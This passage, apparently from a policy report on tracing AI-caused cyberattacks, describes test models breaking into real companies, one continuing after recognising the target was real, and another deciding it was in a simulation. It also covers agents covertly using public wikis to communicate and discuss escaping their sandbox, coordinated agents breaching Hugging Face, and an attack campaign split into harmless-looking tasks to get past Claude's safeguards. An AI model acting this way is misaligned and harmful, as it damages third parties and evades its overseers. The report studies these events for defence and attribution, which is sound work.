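| Model | Outside organisations entered | Response to signs that a target was real |
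|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | One, in four runs | Carried on |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | One, after its code had run on 15 real systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic's unreleased research model | One, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |
| A Google Gemini model | Three | Stopped each time |
| Meta's Muse Spark | One | Not disclosed |

In Anthropic's tests, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, it did. The four Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage, extracting passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the model never stopped for that reason.

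In the Mythos 5 case, the model published a harmful software package, which stayed online for about an hour. The model had written in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that everything was staged, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. One of the machines that ran the package belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that machine to go further into the company's systems. Neither the model's task nor its earlier reasoning had mentioned the company.

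The Google incidents happened in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the model guessed a password in one case and used login details from public repositories in the other two. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google learned of this from Irregular only in late July. Google did not disclose the incidents until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, reasoning that the companies had not been harmed.

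Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Irregular replied that the incident involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. A sandbox is the sealed environment in which a test takes place.

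These cases are weaker evidence of AI acting on its own than the number of companies suggests. Irregular says they all came from the same fault in its testing environment, so they are closer to one accident than to three. The companies haven't named the victims, so outsiders can't tell whether the cases share any victims or how many victims were in another country. Most of the evidence also comes from the firms whose models did the damage, although Anthropic has been arranging a review by METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

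The incidents also differ in how far the models acted without instruction. In a capture-the-flag test, the model has been told to break into something, so if it mistakenly attacks a real company, it has the wrong target but hasn't decided for itself to attack. Anthropic likewise considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That seems right for the early part of most runs, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after its reasoning had identified the company as real. The British runs are better evidence of uninstructed action, because nothing in the task required an agent to deceive a stranger.

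Newer models may handle this better. Anthropic notes that its most recent model stopped, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that weren't designed as an experiment. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini, which stopped, with Claude, which did not. Opus 4.7 did not stop, but Anthropic's research model did.

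Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while the British figure is about one in twelve. The tests were so different that neither number predicts how often an agent in ordinary use would do the same. The tests do show that such acts are possible and that victims can easily miss them. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't find it until late July. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything. By contrast, NotPetya's victims knew at once because their screens went dark.

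The Morris worm paralysed computers, which Morris didn't intend, but it was still following a rule he had written, and other programmers could find that rule in the code. NotPetya's code had no working way to restore files, which suggested that its creators wanted destruction rather than money. A model's weights don't give this kind of evidence about an attacker's intent, because the same weights used in a break-in may also help someone else with a spreadsheet.

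### Other ways in which AI differs

Unrelated hackers have long used the same tools. Security testers use a commercial program called Cobalt Strike to imitate attackers, and both criminals and state hackers have abused it. General-purpose models have far more users, nearly all of them innocent, so identifying the model used in an attack hardly narrows the list of suspects. However, a company that hosts a model can cut off a customer who misuses it, which isn't possible with a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike.

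AI also reduces the number of skilled people an operation needs. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites Jon Bateman's study of Russian hacking in Ukraine. The attacks became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion because Russia had used up what it had prepared and lacked the people to keep up the earlier level. AI agents would ease that shortage. AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic linked to China.

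Some AI models can search for weaknesses in software used worldwide. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A model like this exposes many companies' software at once, whereas EternalBlue exposed one company's software in every country. Anthropic did not make Mythos generally available, and first gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain critical software.

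The same ability helps defenders, who can find the flaws first. Yang and Zhang, writing for Project Syndicate, doubt that this is enough, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, and a large organisation may need months to repair the ones it knows about. They add that protecting American firms would not protect the American economy. If an attack shut down China's energy system, factories would close and other countries would run short of medicines. That is a good argument for cooperation, but it also applies to earlier cyber tools. NotPetya, for example, disrupted trade far from Ukraine by stopping Maersk's ships and ports.

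AI models differ from earlier cyber tools even more in their abilities beyond hacking. EternalBlue could only help someone break into computers, while an AI model can also answer questions about growing a virus. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody has shown that an AI model has led to such an attack. If one did, investigators examining the pathogen and the laboratory might find no sign that the culprit had received months of advice from a chatbot in another country.

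Persuasion is another such ability. The British agent tried to influence a real person through invented personas, and failed. But it wrote its own messages and responded when the maintainer objected, while older hacking tools could only deliver messages that a person had written.

### Forecasts of more autonomous agents

IAPS expects these abilities to be combined in what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which would run a whole hacking campaign without supervision. To qualify under the Just Security article, an agent would have to carry out an operation that would now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. It would also have to obtain computing power, coordinate its copies and avoid shutdown.

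The researchers think this could be feasible before 2030. They extend two trends in the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by the time a human expert would need. In late 2025, the best model could manage software tasks of about six and a half hours, and that length was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, models would reach a month of work, or 192 hours, after 4.9 doublings, in late 2028. For hacking tasks, the length was only 80 minutes in mid-2025 and was doubling every eight months, so reaching 192 hours would take 7.2 doublings, until the first half of 2030.

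Succeeding half the time may not be enough, since one mistake can alert the defender. At an 80% success rate, the same model could manage only 55-minute software tasks, which would delay the first date by about 20 months. But an attacker who can retry easily may not need a reliable agent. Progress can also be abrupt. According to Just Security, leading models scored close to zero on Irregular's expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late autumn.

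The forecast includes the possibility that an operator might lose control of an agent that can find its own computing power and resist shutdown. The agent would then be a threat in its own right, acting on nobody's behalf. Earlier cyber tools raised this possibility less sharply. The researchers consider it unlikely but serious, and none of the 2026 tests came close to it. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied themselves out or deliberately tried to escape, and AISI's agents did not attack the institute's own systems.

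"Cyberwar's New Frontier", an April 2026 article in Foreign Affairs by Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS, describes hypothetical agents that lie dormant across critical industries and then delete data on a scale that could halt large parts of an economy. IAPS's summary of the article, *In Foreign Affairs*, calls such agents "a fundamentally new category of national security threat".

A sceptic can reply that almost none of this is new. NotPetya deleted data on a huge scale, the Morris worm escaped its author's control, and hackers have automated parts of their work for decades. Cheaper and faster attacks are worse, but governments could counter them by improving the defences they already have.

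Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, goes further and expects AI to favour the defence, because it is good at detection and bad at deception. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to benefit in the short term and defenders in the long term. The British incident fits Maschmeyer's view in one respect, since the agent's deception failed. The Anthropic cases fit it less well, because the victims missed the intrusions even though the attackers relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Even if AI is excellent at detecting intruders, it won't help a hospital or small company that hasn't installed it.

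Maschmeyer's argument is also about whether attackers or defenders will win, and better defences would not make the remaining attacks easier to attribute. For attacks that a person orders, the sceptic is largely right that investigators will use the same kinds of evidence as before, though the technical clues will be weaker and they will rely more on spies. The exception is when an AI acts without instructions. An investigator looking into one of the Opus 4.7 break-ins could have studied the malware, the target and the timing for months without finding an attacker with a motive, because there wasn't one and the explanation was in a test transcript on somebody else's computer.

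## Tracing an agent's activity to its developer

The developer of a hosted model can often look up what an agent did. Everyone else has to start from the traces the agent left and work back to the company. An investigator should do five things, in this order:

1. preserve the records;
2. establish that an AI agent acted, and not a person or an ordinary script;
3. identify the model;
4. identify the developer;
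5. ask the developer to confirm.

Investigators start by preserving records, before they disappear. They leave questioning the developer until last, when they know enough to ask specific questions, because a company can easily be vague in answering a general one.

In May and June 2026, for example, AI agents turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board where they shared answers to timed research questions. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published a report on the incident on 4 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Reuters article that broke the story, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website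 in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reports more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000, which seems to include posts on other sites.

The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. The incident crossed borders, since OpenAI is American and Helmut Leitner, the retired software developer who hosts the wiki, lives in Austria. It did little damage, though the wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* describes the behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam.

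### Preserving the records

Victims naturally want to clean up, but doing so can destroy evidence. A DseWiki moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June. The researchers found the site in late August and could still read the deleted pages because the wiki's software kept an edit history. On a site without an edit history, most of the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

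A victim should save whatever the agent wrote, details of the accounts it created, and the server log, which lists the time and internet address of each request. Many sites delete their logs after a few weeks. The cloud provider also has records of which customer rented a given server at a given time, and the developer may have the agent's instructions and written reasoning.

A foreign government can't simply seize those records. If it is investigating a crime, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets it ask another member state to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. The convention might not have helped with DseWiki, because it isn't clear that filling an open wiki with messages is a crime.

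The researchers worked from public information, without OpenAI's records. Only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. Ars Technica reports that this left gaps in the researchers' account of what the agents did, and that some of their conclusions were educated guesses, including the conclusion that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

### Establishing that an AI agent acted

SiliconANGLE dates the first successful post to 24 May and the last to 22 June. The 17,000 posts in that period average one every two and a half minutes, day and night, which rules out a person typing but not an ordinary script, which could post much faster. The content is better evidence that the posters were AI agents, because they discussed technical questions of the kind that AI companies use to test their models, replied to each other, and called themselves agents.

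However, people sometimes pretend to be agents. In early 2026, posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seemed to show agents founding religions and declaring hostility towards humanity. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but they were operated from about 17,000 human accounts. Researchers then looked for signs of human prompting in the timing of the posts. The software behind many of these agents wakes them at regular intervals, so they post in a steady rhythm unless a person prompts them.

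To measure how regularly an account posted, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 29, 30 and 31 minutes give about 0.03, while gaps of 2, 8 and 80 minutes give about 1.4. Of six episodes that had gone viral, none came from a clearly autonomous agent, and three were traced to accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The method works only for agents that run on a known schedule, and a hoaxer who knew about it could imitate one by posting on a timer.

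A hoax was always less likely on DseWiki. Hoaxers want an audience, and hardly anyone read the site.

### Identifying the model

The evidence on DseWiki pointed to a company but not to any particular model. An investigator can try to identify the model by looking for a fingerprint (a pattern that distinguishes one model's output from another's) or a watermark (a pattern the developer adds on purpose).

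An AI model's answers can be distinctive enough to identify it. In 2025 Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified which of the five had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the distinguishing pattern remained after another model rewrote or translated the text.

A classifier of this kind is of limited use to an investigator. It can only attribute text to the models it was trained to recognize, so it would assign text from an unreleased model to one of those five. Companies often test unreleased models, and outsiders have no samples of those models' writing for comparison. Agents' messages may also be short and full of links, which leaves little style to measure.

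Investigators can also question the model directly. LLMmap, a tool presented in 2025, identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. A victim can rarely use it, because the agent has usually stopped by the time anyone investigates. The agents on DseWiki read each other's messages, so someone might have been able to post the questions there for them to answer, but only while they were still active.

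These accuracy figures also come from tests in which nobody tried to frame someone else. An operator can tell one model to imitate another, or train it on the other model's answers, and its fingerprint then becomes evidence against the wrong company.

Watermarks allow a more exact calculation. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and the model slightly prefers green. Ordinary text should be about half green. If a message has *n* words and *g* of them are green, the test statistic is

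z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

A 200-word message with 130 green words has a z-score of about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 messages. A 20-word message with 13 green words has the same proportion, but about 13% of unmarked messages of that length would have at least as many. A watermark is therefore much stronger evidence in a long report than in a short post.

A watermark is weaker evidence if it can be forged. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could learn the pattern of several leading watermarks by querying the model, for under $50, and then forge it with a success rate of over 80%. Suppose that 1% of the messages the developer's model didn't write came from somebody who wanted to frame the developer. If 80% of those forgeries succeeded, the watermark would appear in about 0.8% of the messages the model didn't write. Finding it would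 then multiply the odds that the model was the source by at most about 125, compared with 50,000 if forgery were impossible.

Usually only the developer has the key needed to detect a watermark, so an outsider needs the company's help. Someone who runs an open-weight model can often skip the watermarking step, and many systems don't watermark their text. ChatGPT's entry in the AI Agent Index lists identifying metadata for images and a watermark for synthetic speech, neither of which would help trace text posted on a wiki.

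### Identifying the developer

The researchers had several clues that the agents on DseWiki were OpenAI's. The most obvious was that about half of the more than 3,700 names the agents gave themselves, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. But a name rules out almost no other source, since anyone can type it. It can also be wrong without any intent to deceive, because some models trained on ChatGPT's answers identify themselves as ChatGPT.

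About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This makes it unlikely that the agents ran on home computers or on a rival cloud, but Azure has many other customers. Microsoft could probably have identified which customer ran the agents. The researchers could not compel it to do so, but a government might be able to.

Visits from OpenAI's own network are stronger evidence, because an outsider could not easily fake them without getting into that network. The wiki's records first show visits from the network's San Francisco addresses on 21 June, with browsing that resembled a person's. The editing stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

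However, the same thing might have happened if a customer had been running the agents on a model that OpenAI hosts, because OpenAI could have discovered the misuse, looked at the wiki and cut the customer off. The visits show that someone at OpenAI knew about the site, and the timing suggests that the company could stop the agents, but neither shows that OpenAI started them.

The agents may also have continued after the editing stopped. Andrew Yoon, of the California nonprofit CivAI, told Reuters that he had counted 18 more sites the agents used between May and July. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reported that Slade Byrd also said newer findings pointed to activity after the period his group had covered. Someone may have closed off the wiki but left the agents running.

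Investigators linked the extra sites to DseWiki by looking for identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. Their totals ranged from about 10 to 23 sites, and Reuters could not verify each claim. A copycat could have taken the strings from the wiki, but would have had little reason to paste them onto a high-school chemistry site in the same weeks.

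### Agent identifiers

Tracing would be much easier if agents carried reliable identification. The AI Agent Index notes that ChatGPT identifies itself to websites through user-agent strings and published ranges of internet addresses. A user-agent string is a line of text in which a program names itself. Any program can send any string, so Botcrawl's bot directory entry *ChatGPT agent* warns site owners to treat these strings as signals, not proof. An address is harder to fake because the website sends its reply there.

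A cryptographic signature is better still. When the programmer Simon Willison inspected a request from ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates its own browser, he saw a user-agent string that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. But Willison also found a signature, which worked as follows:

- OpenAI signs the request with a private key. The signature covers the website's address, the page and the type of request.
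- The request includes a random number and an expiry time, in this case one hour after its creation.
- The website downloads OpenAI's public key and checks the signature. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI publishes its keys in a directory for this purpose.

A forger without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a new request. A copy of an old request works only for the same page and only until it expires, and a website can block copies by refusing any random number it has already seen. Unless someone steals the key, a valid signature is close to proof that OpenAI's system sent the request.

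A signature doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted the request sent. Cloudflare classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. A missing signature is also very weak evidence, because a developer may not sign requests from an agent in an internal test, and a criminal running an open-weight model certainly won't. Signatures will rarely lead a government to the wrong company, but most of the agents it would want to trace could easily be unsigned.

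Site owners can also try to trace an automated visitor to its developer by putting a different invented phrase in each visitor's copy of a page and later asking chatbots about the page. If a chatbot keeps repeating a phrase that only one visitor saw, that visitor probably collects data for it. Researchers have used this technique on 22 commercial AI systems. It should work for crawlers that feed a public product, but it probably wouldn't identify an agent in a closed test, because the public can't question the model behind it.

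### Weighing the clues

Investigators can combine uncertain clues using odds. Before looking at the clues, they estimate the odds that a suspect is responsible. They then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is how many times more likely the clue would be if the suspect were responsible than if someone else were.

The table applies this to the claim that OpenAI itself was running the agents on DseWiki. All the numbers are invented, and the table assumes for illustration that the wiki's log contained page requests from the IP addresses OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT.

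| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Names that mention OpenAI | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Azure addresses | 3 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Requests from ChatGPT's addresses | 10 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| Visits from OpenAI's network, then a halt | 5 | 75 to 1 | 98.7% |

The 98.7% probability depends heavily on who "somebody else" might be. An OpenAI customer could also have rented servers from Azure, given the agents those names and had ChatGPT fetch the pages. If a customer was just as likely as OpenAI to produce those three clues, each of their ratios falls to 1. That leaves only the visits from OpenAI's network, so the odds are 1/4 × 5, or 1.25 to 1, a probability of 56%. If OpenAI might well have visited the wiki to investigate a customer, even a ratio of 5 is too high.

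The possibility that a customer ran the agent matters much more for finding the operator than for finding the developer. It does little to weaken the case that the model was OpenAI's, because OpenAI would have developed the model whether it or a customer ran the agent.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent. Somebody who wanted to frame OpenAI would probably have chosen both the names and the Azure servers, so counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate their weight. The result also depends on the starting odds. An investigator who began at 1 to 99 would reach only about 3 to 1, or 75%, with all four clues.

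Investigators can't measure most of these ratios, and a government that published a figure like 98.7% would be claiming far more precision than it had. Working through the calculation is still useful because the investigator has to say which alternative each clue counts against.

### What OpenAI confirmed

An admission is usually stronger evidence than all of these clues, because a company has little reason to confess to something embarrassing that it didn't do. OpenAI did not make one immediately. When Reuters asked about the wiki, a spokesperson said the company could not respond meaningfully to a report that Reuters and the researchers had declined to share with it. The report came out on Friday 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not publicly disclosed what they had done.

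Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the website amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI rejected that description. OpenAI also denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged staff from investigating. It considered the episode misalignment, in which a model departs from what people intended. Until then, it had treated misalignment mainly as a subject for research papers. It added that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

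Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say when it learned of the agents' activity. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks. If the visits on 21 June were by staff who understood what they saw, somebody at OpenAI had known for nearly eleven weeks. Five days after the report came out, Leitner said the company had still not contacted him.

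A government should give the developer specific times, addresses and usernames, even if it keeps the rest of its evidence secret. The developer can then search its logs for them, and would find it harder to reply that it hadn't seen the evidence. If it still denies involvement, the denial is weak evidence unless someone independent can check the same logs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious, and different parties held the evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate through one of OpenAI's file-sharing services, and between 11 and 13 July many of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it announced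 this the next day.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents had carried it out. Hugging Face could see from its records what the agents had done on its machines, but they had planned the attack on OpenAI's machines. Nobody outside OpenAI could have read the messages behind the attack without the company's permission, whereas the agents' messages on DseWiki were publicly readable.

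OpenAI did let three people onto its premises, for a total of six days. Two came from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could also quote from the agents' private reasoning, which the DseWiki researchers never saw.

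The investigation, however, dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or how OpenAI had carried out its own investigation. It therefore can't explain why OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, which is what a government would most want to know before relying on a developer to report the next attack.

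METR and Redwood took no payment, but a group can lose independence in other ways. David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. His criticism seems fair when applied to the scope, which OpenAI set, but may be too harsh on the findings about the agents' behaviour, which rest on internal records that no outsider would otherwise have seen.

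### Traces on government websites

After the wiki report, other groups searched for similar activity. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a report from the research lab Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used data from a service that scans links for malware and from a Portuguese web archive. They found two crude, failed hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and the other against Library and Archives Canada. They also found agents probing many other US government sites aggressively, but not hacking them. They did not find that any agent had obtained information that wasn't already public.

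An intermediary's records may show which page it fetched and when, but not who asked for it, which makes attribution harder. In the Education Department case, agents made more than 200,000 requests on 17 June while looking for school statistics. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the data they wanted matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions from Google. Any developer can use another's published test, so the match doesn't implicate Google.

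Transluce said the tactics in both hacking attempts were consistent with activity already attributed to OpenAI, but it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". That caution seems right, because agents from different developers may well react to the same obstacle in the same way, so similar tactics are weak evidence of who built an agent.

Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* describes what OpenAI has admitted. Its agents had accessed public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and had used credentials they found online to get public data from the Census Bureau. An earlier Transluce report, which Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* summarises, covered cases in the United States and Australia. Together these findings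 range from admitted to unattributed:

| Website | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Admitted |
| SEC and Census Bureau, US | Admitted |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Activity resembled the DseWiki agents'; OpenAI has also acknowledged it |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | Activity resembled the DseWiki agents' |
| Department of Education, US | Similar tactics; OpenAI was still investigating in late September |
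| Library and Archives Canada | Similar tactics |
| University of New Mexico digital library | No specific match reported |

The resemblance Transluce noticed in the case of the Australian institute turned out to be right, which is limited evidence that its method works. Its view of Data USA also has some support, because one of the page titles that agents used on DseWiki contained "DataUSA". But one confirmed match is too few to estimate how often the method is wrong.

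Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, linked OpenAI's agents to data collection from 55 websites but had the additional problem that records of some of this activity had disappeared or become inaccessible, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*. The headline goes further than the firm did. Its co-founder Pippa Thompson called it "possible" that the agents were deliberately covering their tracks, but the firm couldn't tell whether they were or whether test conditions had led them to work that way. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* notes that the investigation took 48 hours and used only public data, so the list of 55 sites is best treated as a set of leads.

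Missing records also make reassurance less convincing, because an investigator who finds no theft of private data in the surviving records cannot rule out theft that the missing ones would have shown. OpenAI may still have the agents' side of the exchange in its own logs. In late September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

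## Finding who directed the model

Identifying the model behind an attack does not identify who used it. Suppose investigators are 90% sure which model carried out an attack, and three groups are equally likely to have used that model. Each group then has a 30% chance of being responsible, and there is a 10% chance that the attacker used some other model. Even certainty about the model would raise each group's chance only to 33%.

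Evidence about people shifts the odds much more. Suppose investigators find a payment record that is ten times as likely to exist if group A was responsible than if anyone else was. The odds that A was responsible rise from 30:70 to 300:70, a probability of 81%. Who holds evidence like this depends on how the attacker got access to the model.

| Case | Best evidence | Who holds it | How a foreign government could get it |
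|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, attacker's own account | Prompts, payments and login addresses | The host | Ask the host, or ask its home state for a court order |
| Hosted model, stolen account or key | Prompts and login addresses, under an innocent customer's name | The host and that customer | As above; it can also search the customer's records if the customer is on its territory |
| Open-weight model on private machines | Files on the machines | The attacker | Seize the machines or spy on them |
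| Stolen weights | Traces of the theft, then files on the thief's machines | The developer and the thief | Rely on the developer to report the theft, or spy on the thief |
| Uninstructed action | The task, the agent's permissions and its written reasoning | The operator, and the host if there is one | Ask the operator, or ask its home state to compel it |

### Hosted models and provider logs

A hacker who uses a hosted model sends much of the attack plan to the company that hosts it, whereas an ordinary hacker plans on machines that the victim can't see. The host can read the instructions, see which targets the hacker tried without success, and compare all this with the account's payment and login records. A hosted model can therefore make an attack easier to attribute than ordinary hacking, contrary to the argument that harm from AI is untraceable. Anthropic used automated safeguards and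 its own investigations to find 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

People also tell chatbots things they would hide from the police. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes some workers at a romance scam in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Another group posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote its prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Hong Kong.

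A foreign government can ask the company hosting the model to share its logs. If the company refuses, the government usually turns to mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain a court order. This often takes months. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let them send orders directly to American companies in serious criminal cases, though the orders can't target Americans. Even a valid order may come too late, because hosts routinely delete old logs. Some business customers also have contracts under which the host keeps no prompts.

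### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of a host tracing an attack is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September, spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

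The operators built a framework that ran the attacks through Claude. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that each looked harmless on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This kept the campaign going for a while, but its sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it.

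Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions in each hacking campaign. It first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

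The percentage appears to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that didn't work. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

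Anthropic's report names a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving reasons, but Klein gave some to CyberScoop. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence he could not disclose.

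The office hours remained a clue, though AI was expected to weaken it, because people still had to start and approve the work and Anthropic's logs recorded when they did. But the hours are stronger evidence of a link to China than of a link to its government, since private employees keep similar hours.

The choice of targets is better evidence that a state directed the model, though it isn't conclusive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, which targeted about fifty organisations, scouted foreign government networks and collected foreign military documents. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. An investigator who knew only the targets might well have blamed a ministry. But students can also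 work for a ministry, so identifying them doesn't settle whether the state directed them.

The overlap with earlier state hackers is probably the strongest clue Klein mentioned, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to assess without the technical details.

China rejected the accusation the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, Lin says he is not familiar with the specifics, calls the accusation groundless and without evidence, and says China opposes hacking.

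Some Western security researchers also complained about the lack of evidence. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, technical traces that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the report contained nothing that defenders could act on and described only off-the-shelf techniques. BleepingComputer, a technology news site, asked for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

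Publishing the indicators would have let other organisations check whether the group had attacked them, and let independent analysts test the overlap with known Chinese hackers. It still wouldn't have shown who employed the operators. Anthropic's 2026 report improves on this by including indicators for several groups.

### Status reports from a ChatGPT user

OpenAI's 2026 report describes a case where the logs showed more than the attack itself. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

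Other status reports described a much larger effort against dissidents and foreign critics, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI checked some of this against public evidence and found a hashtag from the Takaichi report on several websites, along with memes attacking her. The user had also described faking a dissident's death, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 on fake obituaries and gravestones for the same man. These matches make it unlikely that the user invented everything.

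Victims of an influence campaign rarely see the organisers' progress reports. But people exaggerate in such reports, and OpenAI couldn't confirm every claim. The Takaichi campaign seems to have achieved very little, since most of the posts OpenAI found had no engagement. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a later case in which the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had not been involved. A government that treated those logs as a confession would have blamed Russia for things it didn't do. OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia but did not identify who was ultimately behind them.

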